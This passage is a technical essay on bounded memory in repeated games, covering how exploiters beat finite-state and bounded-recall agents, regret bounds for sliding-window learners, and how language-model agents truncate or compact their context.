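An agent with n states can run only a finite number of machines. In matching pennies, there are n choices of starting state, 2^n ways to assign heads or tails to the states and n^(2n) ways to fill in the transitions. Multiplying these gives about 10^24 machines for an agent with 10 states.

Ben-Porath describes an exploiter that eventually beats every machine on a list. It first assumes that the agent is running the first machine, and plays the reply that wins every round against it. If the agent makes a move that machine wouldn't make, the exploiter assumes instead that the agent is running another machine that fits all the moves so far, and that this machine is in the state it would have reached by now. Each switch rules out at least one machine, so the switching eventually stops, and the exploiter then wins every round. Choosing a machine at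 random doesn't help the agent in the long run, because the same exploiter beats every machine it could choose.

The exploiter needs up to n states for each machine on the list, or about 10^25 states when n is 10. Much smaller exploiters can also win, but they still need far more states than the agent.

### A cycle of coin tosses

Suppose the exploiter has m states, where m may grow with n. Ben-Porath's main theorem is that if ln(m)/n tends to 0 as n grows, the payoff the agent can secure tends to 0, the value of the one-round game. An exploiter with n² states, or even n^100, therefore gains nothing in the limit.

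To protect itself, the agent tosses a coin n times before play begins and then repeats the results forever. This takes n states, one for each toss.

The first case is an exploiter that follows one fixed plan for n rounds. Each toss is independent of everything before it, so the coins match with probability one half whichever side the exploiter shows. By a standard bound on sums of coin tosses, the chance that the agent averages less than −ε over the n rounds is at most e^(−ε²n/2).

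In later cycles, the exploiter has seen the same tosses before. However, it can carry information from one cycle to the next only through its current state. It starts each cycle in one of its m states, and each state leads to one fixed plan. If the agent's tosses do well enough against all m plans, they do well enough in every cycle. The chance that they fail against at least one plan is at most

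m × e^(−ε²n/2).

This chance tends to 0 if m grows more slowly than every exponential function of n. The table shows the largest exploiter for which the chance is at most 1%.

| Agent's states n | Loss per round ε | Exploiter's states m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | about 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | about 4.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | about 3.5 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 5.2 × 10^19 |

The agent needs many states for this protection. With only 10, the bound is too weak to be useful. However, Neyman points out that the argument counts only the plans the exploiter could be following at a given moment. The agent is therefore just as safe if the exploiter also has a clock that doesn't count towards its memory.

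### Guessing the agent's cycle and trying again

Conversely, Neyman proves that K × n² × 2^n states are enough for the exploiter to hold the agent close to its pure-strategy guarantee of −1, where the constant K depends on how close. In other games, the number of actions available to the agent replaces the 2 in 2^n.

The exploiter's states form a grid with n columns. Before play begins, the exploiter tosses coins to fill each row with a guess at the agent's next n moves, and picks a random return column for each row. It starts at the beginning of the first row and always plays the opposite of the move it expects. After a correct guess it moves one column to the right, and after a wrong guess it goes to the start of the next row. If it gets all n guesses right, it jumps to the row's return column and continues from there.

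While the guesses are correct, the exploiter shows the opposite of the agent's coin, so the agent's current state determines both players' moves and the agent's next state. The agent has n states, so after n such rounds it must be back in a state it occupied earlier in the row. If the return column is the one for that state, the same guesses will be correct again, and the exploiter wins every round from then on.

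Suppose a three-state agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and is about to show its second head. Its next three moves are heads, tails, heads, and then these repeat. In a row with these three predictions, the exploiter gets through all three columns. If the return column is the first, the exploiter has found the cycle. If it is the second, the exploiter predicts tails, sees heads and moves to the next row. If it is the third, the exploiter predicts one more move correctly and the next one incorrectly.

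A row has a 1 in 2^n chance of containing the right moves and, if it does, at least a 1 in n chance of having the right return column. With K × n × 2^n rows, the chance that no row has both is at most about e^(−K), which is 0.7% when K is 5.

| Agent's states n | n² × 2^n | Exploiter's states with K = 5 | Average length of search, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 | 512,000 | about 21,500 rounds |
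| 20 | about 419 million | about 2.1 billion | about 42 million rounds |

The search is shorter than you might expect from the number of states, because a run of random guesses lasts only about two rounds on average. The exploiter also loses almost nothing during the search, because a random guess is right half the time.

The exploiter's advantage looks less extreme when memory is measured in bits. A machine with a million states needs 20 bits to record its current state, while an exploiter of this design needs a little over a million bits, about enough to write down the agent's longest cycle. The agent also has to store the million tosses in that cycle, but they are part of its program, which the number of states doesn't measure.

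The two theorems don't cover exploiters whose size is exponential in n but smaller than 2^n. Neyman conjectures that the agent's payoff changes continuously as the exponent grows, except perhaps at one critical value.

### Playing a long cycle with a short window

An agent with a window of n rounds can also prepare a cycle of coin tosses, but it must be able to tell from the last n rounds which toss comes next. Lehrer (1988), in *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies*, proved a theorem for windows similar to Ben-Porath's for machines. If the exploiter's window has length m and ln(m)/n tends to 0, the agent can still secure an average close to 0.

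In matching pennies, the exploiter's window of m rounds can have 4^m different contents, so the exploiter may have as many as 4^m plans at the start of a cycle. The agent's cycle must be much longer than m to withstand them all, but the agent's own window may be much shorter than m, so the proof needs an extra step.

It can do so if no run of n tosses occurs twice in the cycle, because the last n tosses then identify the next one. De Bruijn sequences have this property by design, and random sequences almost always have it if they aren't too long. Two given places in a random cycle begin the same run of n tosses with probability 2^(−n). A cycle of length L has about L²/2 pairs of places, so the chance of any repeat is at most about

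L² / 2^(n+1).

With a window of 40 rounds and a cycle of 100,000 tosses, the chance of a repeat is less than 0.5%. If a repeat occurs, the agent can discard the sequence and toss again before play begins. The bound used for machines shows that an exploiter with a window of 350 rounds has less than a one in a million chance of winning more than 0.1 per round. With a window of 60 rounds, the agent can use a cycle of 100 million tosses, which gives it the same protection against an exploiter with a window of 360,000 rounds. Adding 20 rounds to the agent's window therefore lets it withstand an exploiter with a window about a thousand times longer than before.

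An exploiter can still win if its memory window is long enough. Bavly and Peretz note that a player can in effect predict its opponents if its window exceeds some exponential function of theirs.

### Short games protect the agent

Even an exploiter with unlimited memory needs time to learn the agent's rule. An agent with a window of 40 rounds can play 100,000 rounds without repeating its cycle of coin tosses, so the exploiter sees only new tosses and remembering the old ones doesn't help it.

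Neyman proves more generally that, for some constant c, an unrestricted exploiter gains nothing in the limit from games of at most e^(cn) rounds against an agent with a window of length n. In matching pennies, the argument covers games much shorter than 2^(n/2) rounds. Neyman also conjectures that the exploiter wins almost every round, on average, once the game is longer than some larger exponential function of n.

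A theorem in Neyman and Okada (2005), in *Growth of Strategy Sets, Entropy, and Nonstationary Bounded Recall*, proves this conjecture. The exploiter keeps a list of every rule the agent could be using. Before each round, it works out what each remaining rule would do, and expects the move that most of them would make. If it is wrong, it can cross off at least half the list. An exploiter that starts with N possible rules can therefore be wrong at most log₂ N times, however long the game lasts. After T rounds of matching pennies, the agent's average is at most

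−1 + 2 log₂(N) / T.

With a window of one round, the agent has 16 possible rules and four possible initial memories, or 64 combinations, so it can win at most six rounds. With a window of n rounds, it can win at most 4^n + 2n rounds, which is just over a million when n is 10. Once the game lasts much longer than 4^n rounds, these wins hardly affect the average, as Neyman conjectured.

Finite-state machines can win far fewer rounds against this exploiter. An agent with 10 states has about 10^24 machines to choose from, so it can win at most 79 rounds. With 1,000 states, it can win at most about 21,000 rounds, or about 2% of a million-round game.

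Neyman also conjectured that, in a game of T rounds, an unrestricted exploiter can hold a machine to its pure-strategy guarantee if the machine's number of states grows more slowly than T/log T, and that the machine can secure the value of the one-round game if the number grows faster. Neyman and Okada's theorem proves the first half, because the logarithm of the number of n-state machines grows in proportion to n log n. It doesn't prove the second half, or even Neyman's weaker conjecture that the machine is safe if its number of states is at least some fixed fraction of T.

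For windows, Neyman's two results left a wide range of game lengths unexplained. An agent with a window of 40 rounds is safe in a game much shorter than a million rounds, and loses almost everything in one much longer than 10^24 rounds. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the limiting value in terms of the one-round game, the length of the repeated game and the players' windows. Neyman had asked for this kind of formula to describe the change from safety to defeat.

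### What partial unpredictability is worth

Neyman and Okada also calculate what an agent can secure if it is only partly predictable. They use entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a random choice in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a move the exploiter can predict with certainty has none.

Suppose the number of rules an exploiter could tell apart within t rounds grows like 2^(γt). The agent then has at most γ bits of unpredictability per round on average. In matching pennies, Neyman and Okada's theorem implies that the agent can secure at most γ − 1 per round if γ is between 0 and 1. It can reach this limit with some sets of fixed sequences.

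An agent with half a bit of entropy per round can therefore secure −0.5. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin in half the rounds and make a predictable move in the rest. If it instead used the same biased coin in every round, the coin would have to land on one side 89% of the time. The exploiter would bet on that side and hold the agent to −0.78.

### A window that grows slowly

An agent with a fixed window eventually becomes predictable in an endless game. It can avoid this if its window grows, and the growth can be very slow. Neyman and Okada show that in matching pennies, a window that stays below about half of log₂ t at round t secures a payoff of only −1 against an opponent with perfect memory. A window that stays above 2 log₂ t by some fixed proportion secures 0.

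| Round t | Window too short to help, below about | Window long enough, above about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 million | 10 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 15 | 60 |

The agent again prepares random tosses and must tell from its recent moves which toss comes next. At round t, it could confuse its place in the sequence with about t earlier ones. With a window slightly longer than 2 log₂ t, the chance of confusing it with a given earlier place is a little less than 1/t², so the chance of any confusion at round t is a little less than 1/t. If the window exceeds 2 log₂ t by a fixed proportion, these chances have a finite sum over all rounds, so almost surely only finitely many rounds are ambiguous. The agent can play fixed moves in the early rounds and start using the random tosses after the last ambiguous round.

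So an agent can protect itself by remembering a tiny fraction of the game, and that fraction shrinks as the game goes on. At round one billion, about 60 rounds of memory are enough.

### Misleading takes less memory than predicting

An exploiter can profit by being hard to predict instead of by predicting the agent, as the seller with the varying prices did. In matching pennies, an agent that can follow the exploiter's fixed cycle wins every round, but one whose memory is too short to follow it does little better than chance.

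Neyman shows that misleading a machine takes far fewer states than predicting it. If an agent has n states, the exploiter can keep its average payoff close to 0 with one fixed cycle whose length is large compared with n log n. The proof uses a random cycle of L coin tosses. Any one machine averages more than ε against it with probability at most e^(−ε²L/2). If this probability multiplied by the number of n-state machines is less than 1, there is at least one cycle against which none of them averages more than ε. That cycle works even if the agent knows it in advance.

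The table compares how many states these two arguments require. Machines with that many states are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work.

| Agent's states | To keep the agent's average below 0.1 with a fixed cycle | To predict the agent with Neyman's grid, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 512,000 |
| 20 | 27,400 | about 2.1 billion |

The difference is greater for windows. The exploiter needs a window only a constant factor longer than the agent's to mislead it, but may need an exponentially longer one to predict it. In matching pennies, the counting argument works with a factor a little above four when the windows are long. Predicting the agent gains the exploiter more, though, because a successful prediction wins the round, while misleading the agent only brings the exploiter's average payoff back to 0. The seller profited from misleading the forgetful buyer because their game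 wasn't zero-sum.

*Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) finds that even less memory is enough when neither player can see the other's moves. Both players choose their whole sequences in advance, and the second player knows the first player's choice. If the second player's sequence must repeat within m rounds, the first player can secure the value with a cycle of at most 2m rounds.

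A very simple cycle can work. If m is 5, the first player can repeat four heads followed by four tails. A reply that also repeats every eight rounds could beat this cycle, but one that repeats within five rounds can't. For example, in a reply of length 4, each move faces heads once and tails once every eight rounds. In a reply of length 5, each move eventually faces every position in the cycle.

This cycle would fail if the second player could watch the coins. A two-state machine could then predict that each coin will match the last and be right in six rounds out of eight. The result therefore applies only to opponents that can't react.

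If windows limit the two sequences instead, the first player's loss tends to 0 as both windows grow, as long as its own window is always one round longer. With windows of three and two rounds, Renault and colleagues find that it loses an average of 1/7 per round. The first player doesn't need any extra rounds if it has two equivalent ways to show heads and two to show tails, because it can use the choice between them to mark its place in a longer cycle. The number of rounds in a window therefore doesn't fully measure memory, since some moves carry more information than others.

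### Two exploiters who coordinate

Two exploiters can increase an agent's losses by coordinating their moves. Bavly and Peretz study a form of matching pennies in which two exploiters and an agent each choose heads or tails. The agent loses 1 if all three choose the same side, and otherwise nobody wins or loses. If the exploiters toss separate coins, the agent loses an average of 1/4 per round. If they always choose the same side as each other but the agent can't predict which, it loses an average of 1/2.

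The exploiters draw their rules separately before play begins, so they start with no shared secret, but they can create one during play that the agent later forgets. Two exploiters with windows of k rounds can come close to playing a joint cycle of 2k randomly chosen, coordinated moves. An agent that watched only their moves would need a window of at least 2k rounds, twice as long as theirs, to predict this cycle.

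However, the agent can also store information in its own moves. Bavly and Peretz use this to prove that if the agent's window has length m, the exploiters' coordination, measured in entropy per round, is at most proportional to k/m. As m becomes many times larger than k, the exploiters can do little better than randomize independently. But for any fixed multiple, there are games in which they can still coordinate almost perfectly.

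### Tossing a new coin every round

When a deterministic agent draws a 10-state machine before play begins, its choice has less than 80 bits of entropy, and the agent can't add more entropy later.

An agent that tosses a new coin every round adds one random bit each time. Its next move is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever has happened before, so its expected payoff in each round is 0 whichever side the exploiter shows. This holds however much the exploiter remembers and however long the game lasts, so the agent needs only one state. If each state must have a fixed action and only the transitions can be random, the agent needs two states, one for heads and one for tails.

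The exploiter must not be able to predict the tosses. A program that computes seemingly random numbers from a formula and a starting value is still a deterministic machine, though it may have a huge number of states.

### When one wrong move is permanent

Fresh coin tosses are enough in matching pennies because every round repeats the same game. In a stochastic game, the players' moves can change the game they play next. The best-known example is the Big Match. In each round, the exploiter chooses 0 or 1 and the agent tries to predict the choice, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the agent ever predicts 1, it earns that round's payoff in every later round, whatever either player does.

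The value of the Big Match is 1/2, but an agent that remembers nothing can't guarantee itself any positive amount in the long run. If the agent predicts 1 with the same small probability in every round, an exploiter can always choose 0 and wait until the agent predicts 1, after which the agent earns 0 forever. If the agent never predicts 1, the exploiter can always choose 1, and the agent is always wrong.

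Letting the probability change over time doesn't help the agent. If the probabilities of predicting 1 have an infinite sum, the agent almost surely predicts 1 eventually, and the exploiter can again always choose 0. If the sum is finite, the exploiter chooses 0 until the agent is unlikely ever to predict 1, and then chooses 1 in every later round. The agent's predictions therefore have to depend on the exploiter's past choices.

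*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that an agent can come as close as it likes to the value of any stochastic game using a number of memory states that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An earlier result by Mertens and Neyman (1981) used a number that grows in proportion to the number of rounds itself. The new strategies update the agent's memory at random, and they work even if the exploiter can see which memory state the agent is in.

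Hansen and colleagues prove that in the Big Match, if the agent has a fixed number of memory states and the exploiter can see them, the exploiter can hold the agent's long-run average payoff as close to 0 as it likes. This is true even if the agent knows the round number and can randomise both its moves and its memory updates. They had earlier found strategies for the Big Match that come close to the value with a fixed number of states, but the agent must keep its memory state private and know the round number.

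Random updates let an agent hide its memory state or make do with less memory. If a fixed rule determines each update, an exploiter that knows the rule and watches the game can work out the agent's memory state. Hansen and colleagues show that in the Big Match, an agent with a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the round number needs a number of states at least proportional to the number of rounds to secure any positive payoff. With random updates, the number of states grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, which for a million rounds is about 20 in base two.

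A deterministic exploiter is also vulnerable in this game. Neyman reports a result by Mor Amitai (1989) that an agent can secure 1 instead of 1/2 against an exploiter with n states if the agent's own number of states is some polynomial in n. While the agent keeps predicting 0, the exploiter must settle into a cycle within n rounds. If the cycle contains no 1s, the agent is right in every round of it. Otherwise, the agent needs to predict a 1 correctly only once.

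## A learner that weighs only its most recent rounds

The agents in the last section mostly chose a rule before play began and kept to it. A learner instead adjusts its actions based on which ones have earned high rewards so far. A learner that uses every past round can do nearly as well in the long run as the best single action, whatever the rewards are. But if it applies the same method only to its most recent rounds, an exploiter can design a cycle of rewards that makes the learner fall short by a fixed amount per round, however many rounds it remembers.

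### Learning from rewards

In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of d actions, usually at random with probabilities that it sets. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1 in that round, and the learner then sees all the rewards, including those of the actions it didn't pick. Its regret is the total reward of the best single action over the whole run minus the learner's own total. If one action's rewards total 60 over 100 rounds, the other's total 45 and the learner's total 55, its regret is 5, or 0.05 per round.

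Hedge is a standard method for keeping regret low. It adds up each action's rewards so far and picks action i with probability proportional to e^(ηRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the action's total and η is a small number that sets how fast the learner reacts. For a run of 10,000 rounds, η might be 0.008. With two actions, Hedge picks each half the time when their totals are equal. It picks the action with the higher total about 69% of the time when the totals differ by 100, and over 99.9% of the time when they differ by 1,000.

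With a suitable η, Hedge's regret per round is at most √(ln d / T). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.008. Hedge can achieve this by storing only the difference between the two actions' total rewards, rather than the past rounds themselves. If all rewards are 0 or 1, that difference fits in 15 bits.

Hedge is a mean-based learner, which means it hardly ever picks an action that has fallen well behind. More exactly, there is a number γ such that whenever one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner picks the worse one with probability less than γ. This γ must shrink towards zero as T grows. The definition doesn't restrict the learner when the totals are close.

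In *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024) study what happens when such a learner uses only its last M rounds. A company that erases data after a fixed period might have to learn this way, and people also tend to give recent events more weight. They note that language models with a fixed context window are bounded-recall learners too.

### A reward cycle in four phases

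Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that one fixed cycle of 3M rounds gives every learner of this kind a regret of at least about 1/18 per round when M is large. Two actions are enough for this.

| Phase | Rounds | Rounds when M = 6 | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 to M | 1–6 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversal | M + 1 to 5M/3 | 7–10 | 0 | 1 |
| Return | 5M/3 + 1 to 2M | 11–12 | 1 | 0 |
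| Blank | 2M + 1 to 3M | 13–18 | 0 | 0 |

The next table follows a learner with M = 6 that picks whichever action has the higher total over the last six rounds and splits ties evenly. The table shows the totals before the learner chooses.

| Round | Total for action 1 | Total for action 2 | Learner picks | Action that pays | Learner collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Either | 1 | 0.5 |
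| 2–6 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Either | 2 | 0.5 |
| 11–12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 13–18 | 2 falling to 1 | 4 falling to 0 | Varies | Neither | 0 |

The learner collects 6 on average. By always picking action 1, it would have collected 8.

The learner is slow to switch during the reversal because the opening gave action 1 a large lead. It then chooses wrongly again in rounds 11 and 12. Action 1 yields a reward in both rounds, but its total stays at 2 because an old reward from the opening leaves the window each time a new one enters, so the learner does not switch back.

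When M is large, the learner collects nearly all of the M rewards in the opening. It needs M/2 rounds of the reversal to switch actions, which leaves M/6 rounds in which it picks the right one. It collects almost nothing in the return phase, so its total is about 7M/6. Always playing action 1 yields M + M/3, or 4M/3. The gap is M/6 per cycle, or 1/18 per round over the cycle's 3M rounds.

### Why a longer window doesn't help

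A learner with a longer window needs proportionally more rounds to notice that the better action has changed, and the exploiter makes every phase longer in the same proportion. For the learner that splits ties evenly, the exact amounts are:

| Window M | Cycle length | Learner collects | Best single action collects | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 0.111 |
| 60 | 180 | 69 | 80 | 0.061 |
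| 600 | 1,800 | 699 | 800 | 0.056 |
| 6,000 | 18,000 | 6,999 | 8,000 | 0.056 |

Because of the two ties, this learner loses one extra unit per cycle, which matters less as M grows. The rest of its loss stays at 1/18 per round.

The blank phase makes the loss repeat. By its end, all M rounds in the window have zero payoffs, so the learner retains nothing from the earlier phases and starts the next cycle in the same state as the first. A learner that kept running totals would start the second cycle with action 1 ahead by 2M/3. Action 1 would stay ahead from then on, and the learner would soon stop losing anything to the cycle.

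The exploiter must know M, but it doesn't need to know which mean-based method the learner uses or see what the learner picks. It only has to remember its place in the cycle, which takes 11 bits when M is 600.

Blank rounds simplify the proof, but the exploiter can make the learner lose more by omitting them. The learner would begin each new cycle still favouring action 2 and lose another M/6 in the opening rounds. It would collect about M out of a possible 4M/3 in every 2M rounds, a regret of 1/6 per round.

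### Two blocks of coins

In matching pennies, an even simpler cycle makes the learner lose more. This cycle isn't in Schneider and Vodrahalli's paper, whose theorem gives only a minimum loss. Suppose the learner scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and shows whichever side the exploiter has shown more often in the last 100 rounds. The exploiter repeats 60 heads followed by 60 tails.

When a block of tails begins, the window contains 60 heads and 40 tails, so the learner shows heads. Over the next 40 rounds, each new tail replaces an old tail, so the counts don't change. Heads then start to drop out, and tails need another ten rounds to equal them. The learner is wrong in about 50 of the 60 rounds, and the same happens with the sides reversed when heads return. It matches about one round in six, while always showing heads would match one in two, so its regret is about 1/3 per round.

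Hedge draws a new random action every round, but this protects it less than it protected the coin-tossing agent in the last section, because Hedge almost always picks a side that has a large lead. An exploiter who has arranged such a lead can therefore predict Hedge's choice. The exploiter would gain much less by always showing the side Hedge is currently less likely to pick, because the lead would never exceed two rounds and, with a long window, Hedge would pick each side about half the time.

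The exploiter has to know roughly how long the window is. Blocks of 60 rounds are profitable against windows between 60 and 120 rounds long. Against a window of 130, they backfire, because the learner switches after about five rounds and matches the other 55.

### Opponents that adapt

Zapechelnyuk (2008), in *Better-reply dynamics with bounded recall*, had already shown that a large family of learners can fail when their memory is limited. For each of its actions, a better-reply learner calculates how much more it would have earned by always playing that action over the rounds it remembers. If any actions would have earned more than its actual play, it picks only from those. With perfect recall, a simple strategy of this kind is universally consistent. *Better-Reply Strategies with Bounded Recall* (Zapechelnyuk, 2007) defines this as earning as much in the long run as the best reply to the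 opponent's overall frequencies of play, whatever the opponent does. The same strategy can fall short of this standard when its recall is bounded, however many rounds it remembers.

Saran and Serrano (2010), in *Regret Matching with Finite Memory*, describe an example in which the learner has two actions and its opponent has three. The opponent plays a best reply to the learner's average behaviour over the last m rounds, which are also the rounds the learner remembers. If m is large enough, there is some initial history after which the learner has, in every later round, at least a fixed positive chance of substantial regret over the rounds it remembers.

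Zapechelnyuk's opponent has to watch the learner and remember as many of its moves as the learner does. The four-phase cycle requires neither, and it also works against mean-based learners, a wider class than better-reply learners. But Zapechelnyuk's opponent only responds sensibly to recent play, so a learner might meet such an opponent without anyone having planned to exploit it.

Saran and Serrano study two learners that play each other and remember only the last m rounds. Each sometimes switches from its last action to one that would have earned more in its place over those rounds. Their example has the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first and ε a very small positive number.

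| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 20 | 50, 15 | 60, 20 |
| Down | 10, 30 | 40, 35 | 60 + ε, 25 |

If both players had unlimited memory, the four outcomes in the Left and Centre columns would each occur a quarter of the time in the long run, and both players would average 25. With any finite memory, they spend almost all their time at Up and Right. The row player rarely leaves because it would gain only ε, and the column player would gain nothing by leaving. The row player therefore earns about 60 per round. The column player earns about 20, roughly 5 less than with unlimited memory, although nobody is trying to exploit it.

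The column player has no regret at Up and Right, because regret is measured with the other side's moves held fixed. For the same reason, an agent that always defects against tit for tat has no regret. Cooperating against the same moves would have earned it less, but it earns 1 per round when it could have earned 3 by always cooperating.

### Restarting every M rounds

A learner can avoid the constant loss without remembering more than M rounds, for example by running Hedge for M rounds, throwing away the totals and starting again. Within each block, Hedge's regret against any single action is at most √(ln d / M) per round. This bound holds for the action that is best over the whole run, so averaging over the blocks gives the same bound for the whole run.

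With two actions, the limit is 0.107 per round for M = 60, 0.034 for M = 600 and 0.011 for M = 6,000. It is below 1/18 whenever M is at least 225, and it holds for every sequence of rewards. Saran and Serrano mention a related result by Lehrer and Solan (2009), who restart a learner's memory to reach a correlated equilibrium. In this pattern of joint play, no player would gain by always replacing one of its actions with another.

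In the example with M = 6, suppose the majority learner forgets everything after rounds 6 and 12. It again collects 5.5 in the opening. In round 7 it has no totals and collects 0.5, but it then follows action 2 for the other three rounds of the reversal. It collects nothing in the last two rounds and finishes with 9, one more than the best single action. Restarting the majority rule wouldn't protect the learner against every sequence, so the general guarantee requires restarting a method that has low regret over M rounds, such as Hedge.

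Schneider and Vodrahalli point out that, with this repair, the learner forgets which action is best every M rounds and has to find it again, even if the best action never changes. The learner also needs a clock, because it may have to choose differently after the same M rewards depending on how long ago it last restarted.

### Averaging over possible starting points

Their second repair doesn't require the learner to track the round number. In every round, the learner picks a random starting point within its window and runs Hedge on the rewards since then. Alternatively, it can compute Hedge's probabilities for every possible starting point and use their average.

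To see why this works, suppose M learners each restart every M rounds, with their restarts staggered one round apart. In any round, one has just restarted, another has one round of experience, and so on up to M − 1 rounds. Following a randomly chosen learner is the same as picking a random starting point. Each learner has regret of at most √(ln d / M) per round, so their average does too.

Against the four-phase cycle with a large M, the averaging learner collects about 1.53M per cycle, compared with 1.33M for the best single action and 1.17M for the original learner. It switches actions sooner than the original because it gives recent rounds more weight. The newest round counts for every starting point it could pick, while the oldest round in the window counts for only one of the M.

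No learner with an M-round window can improve on these repairs by more than a constant factor, because M rounds contain limited information. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 either 50% or 51% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the two possibilities differ by 100 rewards on average, while chance typically moves the total by about 50. Over 1,000 rounds, they differ by only 10, while chance moves the total by about 16. A learner that can't tell such actions apart must sometimes pick the worse one. Schneider and Vodrahalli use this to derive a minimum regret proportional to √(ln d / M) for every learner with an M-round window.

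In simulations where the best action changed over time, the bounded-recall learners often did better than the usual versions that remember everything, so limited memory isn't always a handicap when past rounds are a poor guide to future ones.

### Why the learner must use the order of its memories

Hedge with unlimited memory uses only the total rewards and ignores the order in which they arrived. Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that if a learner with a limited window ignores the order of the rewards in its window, some sequence of rewards will cause it constant regret per round, whatever formula it uses.

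In matching pennies, for example, suppose a learner has a window of 100 rounds and its opponent repeats a 100-round sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, in any order. The window always contains 60 heads and 40 tails, so a learner that ignores order shows heads with the same probability p in every round. It matches 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) of the time. Always showing heads would match 0.6 of the time, so the learner's regret is 0.2(1 − p) per round. The learner must show heads nearly always to keep its regret small.

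Suppose the exploiter switches to blocks of 60 heads and 60 tails. For the first 41 rounds of each block of tails, the window again contains 60 heads and 40 tails. The learner can't distinguish this from the earlier sequence, so it shows heads and is nearly always wrong. If it lowers p to do better here, it loses more on the earlier sequence. The same conflict arises with heads and tails exchanged. Whatever probabilities the learner chooses, it loses at least 0.038 per round on one of these sequences. A longer window doesn't help, because the exploiter can lengthen its sequences in proportion.

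The order of the rounds would show the learner which block it is in. Twenty rounds into a block of tails, the last 20 coins have all been tails, and an averaging learner can detect this because many of its possible starting points are recent. A learner with running totals doesn't need the order because its totals change only when a new reward arrives. A window's totals also change when old rewards drop out, and the exploiter can time this to cancel new evidence.

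### Judging a learner on its most recent rounds

A running total, however, can make a learner slow to adapt. Suppose only action 1 earns a point in each of the first 1,000 rounds, and only action 2 does in each of the next 1,000. A learner that picks the action with the higher total chooses action 1 in almost every round and collects about 1,000 points. Playing either action throughout would also have earned 1,000, so the learner has almost no regret over the whole run, even though it chose wrongly in nearly every round of the second half.

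Braverman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model*, use a stricter benchmark that exposes this failure. Each day, they compare the learner's losses over the last W days with those of the best single action over the same days, and they take the largest gap in the run. The best action can change from one window to the next. A learner that does well in every window also does well over the whole run, because the run can be divided into windows, but the example above shows that a learner can do well over the whole run and still do badly in some windows.

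Their learner also faces different limits. It sees only the loss of the action it follows and of one other that it chooses to check. Its memory is limited to a certain number of bits, but it may use them to summarize days that have left the window. The window determines only which days count in judging the learner, whereas in Schneider and Vodrahalli's model it limits what the learner can know.

With n actions, Braverman and colleagues achieve a regret of about √(nW) in every window of W days, up to factors that are powers of log T. The memory used, in bits, also grows only as a power of log T, so the learner can't keep a separate total for each action when there are very many. If the learner can't check a second action each day, its regret in some window must grow almost in proportion to W, however much memory it has.

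The guarantee assumes that all losses are fixed in advance, so it covers an exploiter with a prepared cycle but not one that reacts to the learner's random choices. The mean-based learner from the four-phase cycle would do even worse on this benchmark than on the original one. In rounds M + 1 to 2M, action 2 yields 2M/3 and the learner gets only M/6, so it falls M/2 behind within a single window.

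## Language-model agents whose history is cut or summarised

A language-model agent stores text, unlike the learners in the last section, which stored rewards. It is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's reply, such as placing an order, and adds the results to a growing record. The model retains nothing between calls, so its only information about the task is what the program sends each time.

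The context window, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), limits how much the program can send. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, one million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 also has a one-million-token window (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, but an agent that works for hours can fill much of that with files, web pages and its own reasoning.

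### Four ways to handle a full window

The simplest method is to drop old text. The tools in Anthropic's *Context editing* let a developer clear the results of old actions, such as the contents of a file the agent read earlier, and keep the rest of the conversation. Other programs drop the oldest messages entirely.

Compaction replaces old text with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes the summary. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word, and they can write their own instructions for the summary if the default version leaves out something the agent will need. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar service, but its output is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so users can't check whether it still contains a particular instruction.

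Agents can also save notes in files. *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a setting that warns the model to save what it needs before compaction. Finally, a program can store records outside the context window and search them when a question comes up, which developers call retrieval.

Most agents compact their history before the window is full. Salle and colleagues put the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window, and the default in the UK AISI software is 90%. Developers who use Anthropic's automatic compaction can set the trigger as low as 50,000 tokens. They may want to compact early because models tend to give worse answers as a conversation grows.

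| Method | What the model can read later | Type of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping old text | The most recent text | A window, measured in tokens |
| Compaction | A summary and the text since | A machine whose next state depends on the old summary and the new text |
| Notes in files | The notes the agent opens | Part of the machine's state if the agent always reads them all, otherwise retrieval |
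| Retrieval | The records a search finds | Memory that depends on the question |

### Text as a window or a machine

As Schneider and Vodrahalli noted, an agent that drops its oldest text has bounded recall. Its window is limited by tokens rather than rounds, so one long message can push out many short ones. Programs usually keep the opening instructions in place, but these don't change with events, so they add no memory of what has happened.

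A rolling summary works like a finite automaton. At each compaction,

new summary = f(old summary, text since the last compaction),

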